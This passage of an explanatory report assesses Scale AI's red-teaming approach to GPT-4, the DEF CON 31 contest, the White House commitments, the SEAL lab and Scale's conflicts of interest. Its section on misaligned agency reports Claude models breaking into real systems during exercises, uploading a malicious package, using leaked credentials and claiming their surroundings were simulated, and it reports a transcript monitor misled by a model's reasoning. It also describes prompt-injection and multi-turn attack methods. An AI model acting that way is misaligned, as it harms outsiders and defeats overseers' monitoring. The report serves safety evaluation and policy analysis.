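Responses within a conversation aren't independent, so this is only an illustration. But it shows that people could report a far higher rate than Garak even if their individual prompts were no better. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing unlike measurements in this way undermines many conclusions about which attack works better or which system is safer.

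The presence of code also doesn't show that an attack worked, because harmless code would count as a success and dangerous advice in plain English would count as a failure. Slack and colleagues call Garak's definition generous, which is fair if GPT-4 often answered with harmless code, but they don't report how often it did.

The comparison between generalists and experts depends on self-reports. Generalists flagged 59 percent of their own successes as needing expertise to judge the full extent of the harm. Even if experts had overturned half of those, the generalists' success rate would have been about 56 percent, still higher than that of the unseeded experts. So the generalists may well have been better at getting past GPT-4's safeguards, but it is much less certain whether what they obtained was dangerous.

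Different scoring standards could also explain part of both results. Someone who knows what working malware looks like may score an attempt as a failure where a generalist would call it a success. Experts would then report fewer successes, and the average severity of those successes could be higher because weaker attempts would be excluded. Having a panel of experts score every conversation, without knowing who produced it, would have tested this explanation. Scale's procedure has experts validate the generalists' attacks, but the published scores come from the people who made the attacks.

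The evidence that examples made experts better is weaker still. The 46 and 52 percent rates come from different people, and a few talented attackers could account for the gap. Slack and colleagues give no significance test and don't say how many conversations each group held. If every conversation were independent, each group would have needed about 530 for a six-point difference to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Conversations by the same person are not independent, so the number needed would be higher.

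On the tasks that included an example, the experts started with an attack that had already succeeded, so a higher success rate there would be unsurprising. The report's conclusion attributes the improvement to "automatically generated attacks", but the examples came from generalists as well as Garak, and the report doesn't separate their effects.

Scale's researchers have since become more cautious about such numbers. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) points out that a team that stops after one successful attack will report a 100 percent failure rate for the model. If the team also tries 99 attacks that fail, it will report 1 percent for the same model. The paper adds that one set of bioweapon instructions may matter more than a hundred minor violations.

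### The case for dividing the work

The 59 percent figure is the strongest support for Scale's division of labor. It weakens the generalists' main result, but it also shows why experts should review their attacks. A company that used only generalists would have had a lot of suspicious code and nobody to identify which of it was dangerous.

The variety of the conversations also supports the design. Experts who see earlier attacks might simply copy them, so Slack and colleagues measured how similar the conversations were in meaning. The seeded conversations were about as varied as the others and covered the widest range of topics, including some from Garak's attacks that other people had mostly ignored. Their average similarity to the original generalist conversations was 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated conversations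 about malware would be, but there is no sign that the examples narrowed the experts' thinking.

The second finding is that attacks succeeded more often as conversations went on. The fifth turn is a poor guide to this trend, because every failed conversation reached it, while many successful ones had already ended. But the general pattern has held up. The roadmap by Wang and colleagues reports that models trained to resist single-message attacks remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages, which a scanner that sends one prompt at a time will miss.

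The experiment doesn't test the combination of generalists and experts. Slack and colleagues wrote that the hybrid approach finds new vulnerabilities "more efficiently", but they report no hours or costs. Their results don't show whether Scale would have found more by spending the same budget entirely on generalists, or on experts working alone.

OpenAI has often worked in the opposite order, starting with people and then using software. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes how testers of the image generator DALL-E 3 found gaps in its safeguards. OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like some of theirs and used the larger set as a repeatable automated test. Starting with people suits new capabilities. For example, red teamers working on GPT-4o's speech feature found that it sometimes imitated the user's own voice. Automated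 testing would have covered this fault only if someone had already thought of it. When the weaknesses are already known, Scale's order works well because software can do the dull work before people start. A developer releasing a model with both old and new features needs both approaches.

### Automated attackers since 2023

The ranking of software below human red teamers has not lasted. In February 2025 Scale AI reported that automated attacks had nearly matched professional red teamers. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that succeeded in 84 percent of prompt injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13 percent for human red teamers. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page.

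OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward when it caused a genuine failure, and the defenders earned one when they resisted and finished their original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find stronger and more varied attacks. These attacks are very different from Garak's stock prompts, so the new result doesn't contradict the 2023 one. Slack and colleagues had expected attacking models to outperform templates in longer conversations, but didn't include such models in their experiment.

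Prompt injection also suits automation because success is often easy to check, for example by seeing whether the agent sent a confidential file to the attacker. Judging whether malware would work or a pathogen recipe is complete takes more knowledge. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models were adequate judges of simple matters such as hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Ahmad and colleagues expected this problem to grow, since people will need more expertise to judge the output of more capable models. Scale's third phase has therefore held up better than its second, because software can now do much of the work of inventing attacks, but experts are still needed to judge the results.

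### Models, products and systems

Scale borrowed the stages of a penetration test but applied them to a narrower target. Companies hire penetration testers to break into whole systems, while the red teamers in Scale's 2023 experiment attacked GPT-4 by itself. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that real attackers don't care which parts of a system are AI and exploit the weakest one. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an example that Microsoft's team found in an AI application that processed video. An outdated software component let an attacker use a specially made file to reach internal resources, a flaw that prompting the language model would not have revealed.

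CSET (2025), a policy research center at Georgetown University, similarly notes that how much a model helps a criminal with malware depends on the criminal's skill and the network under attack, as well as the model's answers. Scale's 80 percent success rate is therefore weak evidence of how much GPT-4 increased the danger of cyberattacks. CSET also recommends running the same tests on a version of the model without safeguards, which would have shown how much difference GPT-4's safeguards made. Even then, CSET notes, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none.

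The 2025 roadmap moves Scale's position toward testing whole systems. Wang and colleagues distinguish a model from a product built on it, and a product from the wider system of users, monitoring and staff around it. They want red teamers to test whether a product breaks its safety specification under conditions a real attacker would face. For example, an attack that needs thousands of attempts may be of little practical use, because a company can ban a user who keeps trying to extract malware. This approach follows from Scale's 2023 view that acceptable risk depends on how people will use a model.

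The roadmap also gives "abstract social biases" a lower priority, although harm against groups was one of the five risk areas in 2023. This is less convincing, because bias can be a concrete product fault. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested for it by asking an image generator for secretaries and bosses, running each prompt 50 times, and counting the men and women in the images. Relying on the developer's specification is also a problem, because a developer can write one that is easy to meet. Wang and colleagues partly address this by asking red teamers to look for harms that the specification doesn't mention.

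### The risk that Scale named but did not test

Slack and colleagues warned in 2023 that misaligned agency would cause more severe harm as models gained wider access to tools. Their threat-modeling stage would include this weakness for any model that acts as an agent. But the experiment tested only conversations, so it provides no evidence that the procedure can find such failures.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that illustrate these failures. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models had to find secret information on a target machine. The instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into real systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials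 leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack because the company shared the fictional target's name.

Nobody had tricked these models, so a search for adversarial prompts would not have exposed the problem. Anthropic didn't anticipate it in testing before release either. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The length of the runs also matters, since each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, whereas Scale's red teamers stopped after five turns.

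Scale's definition of misaligned agency is also too narrow for these incidents. It covers actions that are "not aligned with the user goals", but Claude kept pursuing the goal it had been given and harmed outsiders. A tester who asked only whether the agent was serving its user might have passed it. The definition needs to cover agents that do what the user wants by means the user had no right to authorize.

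Anthropic has since added simulated versions of these situations to its tests. In one of them, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic treats the exact rates with caution because its automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior and the models were right that the setting was simulated.

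Monitoring can fail in the same situations. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterward, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the real incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was at stake. When Anthropic showed the monitor the inputs, actions and results without the reasoning, it flagged about half. The year before, Wang and colleagues had recommended testing for this kind of failure by having red teamers try to complete a harmful task without the monitor detecting it.

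## How the approach was used: DEF CON 31, the White House commitments and SEAL

When Scale AI signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI in September 2023, it pointed to the DEF CON 31 red-teaming contest and the Vision. When it later sold evaluation to government agencies, it cited its part in the contest and the launch of its research lab, SEAL, as its track record. Of the contest, the commitments and SEAL, only SEAL clearly followed from the Vision. The organizers had planned the contest, and the White House had drafted the commitments, before Scale published the Vision.

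### The contest at DEF CON 31

In August 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the Generative Red Team Challenge, in which hackers and members of the public tried to make language models misbehave. According to Mislove, an official in the White House science office, the organizers were AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that assesses algorithms. Scale built the platform for the challenge. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

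Scale later slightly overstated its role. In *Our Commitments to Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), it wrote that it "was selected to develop the platform", and credited the White House science office with announcing this. It didn't say who selected it, but many readers would assume the White House did. When the White House announced the event in May, it mentioned only "an evaluation platform developed by Scale AI" and called the exercise independent. Mislove wrote that his office had given the organizers technical help with the design, but didn't mention Scale. Scale's later wording, that it "contributed a red-teaming platform", is more accurate.

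According to the organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations on 21 challenges over two and a half days. They submitted 6,384 of these conversations for grading, and the graders accepted 2,702 as successful. That is 42 percent of submissions, although the slides give 45.39 percent. The higher figure would be right if about 430 submissions had gone ungraded, but the organizers don't explain it.

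Contestants submitted only the conversations they thought had succeeded, so neither percentage is the chance that an attack worked. Accepted submissions made up about 15 percent of all conversations, but that figure may understate how often attacks worked, since some people were probably just exploring.

Contestants had the most success in getting models to make false statements. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*, an account of the organizers' 2024 report, gives success rates of 76 percent for faulty math, 61 percent for geographic misinformation and 45 percent for legal misinformation. More than half of the submissions also succeeded in two security challenges, extracting a hidden credit card number and persuading the model to grant administrator rights on a fictional company's network. It was much harder to make a model excuse human rights violations (20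 percent) or assert that one group of people was less valuable than another (24 percent).

Well-known tricks mostly failed. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions never worked in 580 tries. Including a false premise in the question worked much better. One contestant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy. Qatar is not a significant producer, but the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore.

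The evidence on role play is mixed. The organizers' summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists role play and requests for a story among the successful strategies. ITPro Today reports that the models largely resisted requests to play an evil twin or a kindly grandmother. Both could be true if developers had trained their models against well-known role-play prompts but not against newer ones.

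The organizers also warned that innocent users can mislead a model as an attacker does, by sharing their beliefs and preferences in conversation. A person who believes the claim about Qatar gets the same false answer as the contestant. In the terms of Scale's technical report, much of what the contest found was therefore unreliability in ordinary use, even though the contestants were trying to cause it.

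The results can't show which company's model was safest, because the dataset didn't identify the vendor behind each answer and the systems were very different. Some vendors supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied products with extra layers of protection, so an average success rate across all the systems may not describe any one of them well.

### A public contest and a staged procedure

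The contest did not test Scale's red-teaming procedure, in which software attacks the model first, skilled generalists follow, and subject experts judge the harm. The organizers set 21 challenges in advance, based on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and none specifically asked for malware or weapons. Graders accepted or rejected each submission, but the published results contain no expert assessment of how much harm an answer could cause.

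Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence and co-wrote the 2024 report, argued that public events draw on a wider range of perspectives than professional red teams. That helps when testing for stereotypes and misinformation, which many people can recognize and which affect different groups differently. It helps much less with pathogen recipes, which most contestants couldn't evaluate.

Skill made a difference even in an open contest. The three winners had 58 of their 72 submissions accepted, or 81 percent, nearly twice the overall rate. Winners naturally have better results than average, so this only modestly supports Scale's practice of choosing generalists for their ability to attack models.

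The organizers' full analysis appeared in 2024, too late to shape the Vision or the technical report, though Scale may have learned something from running the platform. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the next year's contest as "less flashy and more procedural", aimed at simulating a realistic evaluation instead of collecting one-off prompts.

### Eight promises to the White House

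Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Scale joined on September 12, along with Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The eight commitments were essentially the same as in July, so the Vision can't have influenced their content.

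In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies. They assessed Scale mainly on Donovan, its AI product for military and intelligence planning. The table gives the breakdown from the paper's preprint. Model weights are a model's learned values, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

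| Commitment | Scale's score | What earned the points |
|---|---|---|
| Red team models, using both staff and outsiders | 1 of 3 | Participation in DEF CON 31 |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 1 of 4 | Membership in the US AI Safety Institute's consortium |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 0 of 3 | Nothing |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 0 of 2 | Nothing |
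| Help users recognize AI-generated audio and images | 4 of 4 | Awarded by default |
| Report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | 3 of 7 | Descriptions of Donovan and a policy on acceptable use |
| Research risks to society | 1 of 4 | A benchmark for hazardous knowledge |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 1 of 3 | A partnership with a think tank on international security |

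Scale claimed that keeping the commitments was "contingent on robust foundation model testing and evaluation", and presented the Vision and its testing platform as contributions. The claim is right about red teaming and safety reports but wrong about protecting weights or marking images as AI-generated, which need security staff and engineering more than evaluators. The contest, the Vision and the platform all came before Scale signed, so they are not evidence that the commitments changed what Scale did.

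The commitments' scope made them an even poorer match for Scale's business. In its *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the White House applied the promises about particular models only to those more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced model. For Scale, that meant models it built itself and excluded the far better known models it tested for other companies.

### How Scale scored

Scale met 11 of the 30 indicators, or 37 percent, compared with an average of 53 percent. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir and Stability AI had the same total, and only Apple scored lower. Four of Scale's points were for marking audio and images, which its flagship models didn't produce. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many companies met these indicators "vacuously". Without those four indicators, Scale met 7 of 26, or 27 percent.

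The point Scale received for red teaming at DEF CON 31 is also doubtful, because its own models weren't attacked there. Wang and colleagues gave Scale no credit for red teaming GPT-4 or for its work on other developers' models, apparently because the commitment concerns a signatory's own products. By that standard, DEF CON 31 shouldn't count either, and Scale would have met none of the three red-teaming indicators.

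Wang and colleagues considered the technical report and the launch of SEAL but gave Scale no points for either. Scale had published a framework for assessing risks to society, but no such assessment of Donovan. They also found no safety evaluation, adversarial test results or account of limitations for the product. These omissions are a more serious criticism than the low total, because Scale had used military planning as an example of why testing should depend on a model's purpose and was now selling a model for military planning.

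The score isn't proof of broken promises. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, but just one of the eight commitments required public reports. A military supplier may have evaluations it can't publish. The commitments were vague enough that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgments. Wang and colleagues also criticize the White House for asking much the same of companies with very different businesses, even asking those that mostly don't develop models to secure model weights.

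They propose that future commitments state what evidence would be sufficient and require regular public reports. Scale could have issued such a report without a new rule. Anthropic, for example, keeps a page listing each of its commitments alongside what it has done.

### SEAL and its four projects

Scale announced its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab on November 8, 2023. *SEAL* (2023) presented the lab as the next step after the August Vision and the September commitments. Scale took the lab's first subjects, including dangerous biological materials, cybersecurity and deceptive AI-generated content, from President Biden's executive order of October 30. The order came out only nine days before the announcement, so it probably influenced the lab's priorities more than Scale's decision to create the lab.

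Scale wanted SEAL to solve a problem it had seen while working for developers. Each company typically wrote its own safety guidelines, and many then had Scale's experts apply them. Writing the guidelines was slow, and companies often did it with little outside feedback, so they could miss important dangers. Small differences between their rules also made the results inconsistent. If one developer counts an unfinished malware script as a violation and another doesn't, a customer can learn very little by comparing their violation rates.

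The proposed solution was a common set of evaluations, developed with standards bodies and offered on Scale's platform. The lab had four research projects:

- Build benchmarks and make their results more reliable and reproducible.
- Use models to help red teamers find attacks.
- Develop LLM graders with training data from Scale's own operations.
- Help human raters, for example with models that write critiques of the answers they are judging.

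The projects on attacks and graders follow up on the two halves of the technical report. A grader trained on human verdicts might also learn to avoid GPT-4's tendency to favor unnecessary refusals.

SEAL's first director was Summer Yue, who came from Google DeepMind. Yue had led research there for the chatbot Bard on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's preferences.

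SEAL's first public rankings measured ability more than safety. According to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, the four leaderboards of 2024 ranked 11 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI on coding, Spanish, following detailed instructions and fifth-grade math. Outside these rankings, SEAL's safety work included the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark that measures hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and for which Wang and colleagues gave Scale a point. The lab also studied attacks that people carry out over several turns, the closest continuation of the 2023 malware experiment.

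In September 2025 Scale added SEAL Showdown, a ranking based on votes by users in more than 100 countries. According to Bloomberg Law's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), it was meant to measure everyday usability for different regions, professions and age groups. This was a considerable change from the Vision, in which Scale relied on experts for the best judgment of quality. Votes can show which model people like to use but are a poor test of whether a medical answer is correct.

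Scale expanded the lab into Scale Labs in March 2026. *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026) lists enterprise deployment, training methods and AI agents as the lab's new subjects. Scale's 2023 experiments did not test agents, but one of the new benchmarks measures whether an agent notices missing information during a long task and asks for clarification.

According to Liu, leading developers cite SEAL's benchmarks when they release models, and OpenAI recommends SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, over an older one. Benchmarks are the part of the original plan that other companies have most clearly adopted. There is less evidence of the common safety standard that SEAL was supposed to help create.

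### Work for the US government

In February 2024 Scale AI announced that it would create a testing framework for the Defense Department's AI office. It planned to write benchmarks for military tasks, such as organizing the findings of after-action reports, and to collect feedback from users. The plan follows the Vision's principle that evaluation should depend on the intended use.

Scale also said that the department had adopted its "comprehensive technical methodology", published "last summer". The date fits the Vision, not the more detailed technical report. The announcement is good evidence that the department hired Scale to develop tests, but weak evidence that it adopted a finished method, especially one that included the voting threshold or the three phases of attack.

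A year later the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's main body for testing advanced models, chose Scale as the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that the institute and Scale would develop the criteria together. Developers of any size could volunteer for a test and decide whether to share the results with safety institutes around the world. In *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI*, Scale argued that this arrangement would save governments from building costly testing facilities.

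This was close in structure to the regime in the Vision, with the government helping to set the tests and a third party running them. But the subjects Scale mentioned were math, reasoning and coding, not the weapons and cyber risks that most need a government's expertise. A developer could also keep a bad result private.

Scale promised details "in the coming weeks", but the agreement does not appear to have led to any published evaluation. The institute's successor has since made testing agreements directly with developers. CIO Dive reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving it access to models before release. Scale could still have a role, but these agreements show that the government did not leave the testing of the most capable models to outside evaluators.

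### Scale's independence as an evaluator

Scale tests the products of companies that pay it. In *Written Statement by Alexandr Wang* (2023), given to the Senate, Scale's founder and then chief executive named OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among its customers. Models from all three soon appeared on SEAL's leaderboards.

Scale might go easy on a large customer, but it also has an incentive to find weaknesses, because it sells the data that can fix them. The Wikipedia article *Scale AI* describes Scale Evaluation, a product from April 2025 that identifies weak points in a model and flags where more training data would help. A customer can benefit from getting both services from one company, but it should be wary of the conflict of interest.

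Leaderboard scores could be skewed even if everyone acts in good faith. If similar groups of Scale's workers write both a developer's training data and a leaderboard's questions, the developer's model may do well partly because it has learned their habits. Keeping the questions private stops developers from training on them directly, but it doesn't stop models from learning the workers' habits, and it means outsiders have to trust Scale's account of the test. Benchmarks that other researchers can run themselves depend much less on Scale's independence.

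Meta's investment in June 2025 sharpened the conflict. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale for $14.3 billion, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). The shares carry no votes, and Scale was to remain independent of Meta. This limits Meta's formal control, but Meta still has a large financial interest in a company that ranks Meta's models against its competitors' models.

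The overlap in leadership is harder to defend. Alexandr Wang stepped down as Scale's chief executive and took a senior job at Meta. As of December 2026, he was both Scale's chairman and chief AI officer of Meta, one of the companies Scale evaluates. Francis deSouza had run Scale since August, and Meta was still a customer.

None of this shows that Scale has changed a score, and competitors' use of its benchmarks suggests that they still find them credible. But a promise of corporate independence doesn't establish who checks the private tests. Scale could have another organization rerun them on Meta's models and could list its commercial ties beside each ranking. Anthropic's 2026 rule that its embedded evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess wouldn't resolve this conflict of interest, because Meta owns part of Scale.

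Scale may be growing less dependent on AI developers. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 Scale laid off dozens of people from the team that refines models for companies like OpenAI and Google. Faisal describes Scale as turning toward enterprise and government clients, although the company said it was still investing in its work for AI labs.

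Scale AI would still have a conflict of interest if it did more government business. In a 2026 proposal for national security testing, it called third-party evaluators the "backbone" of the system and said they would build the benchmarks, run the tests and deliver the findings to the government. If Scale filled that role, officials would rely on it to judge its own customers, including one that owns nearly half of the company.
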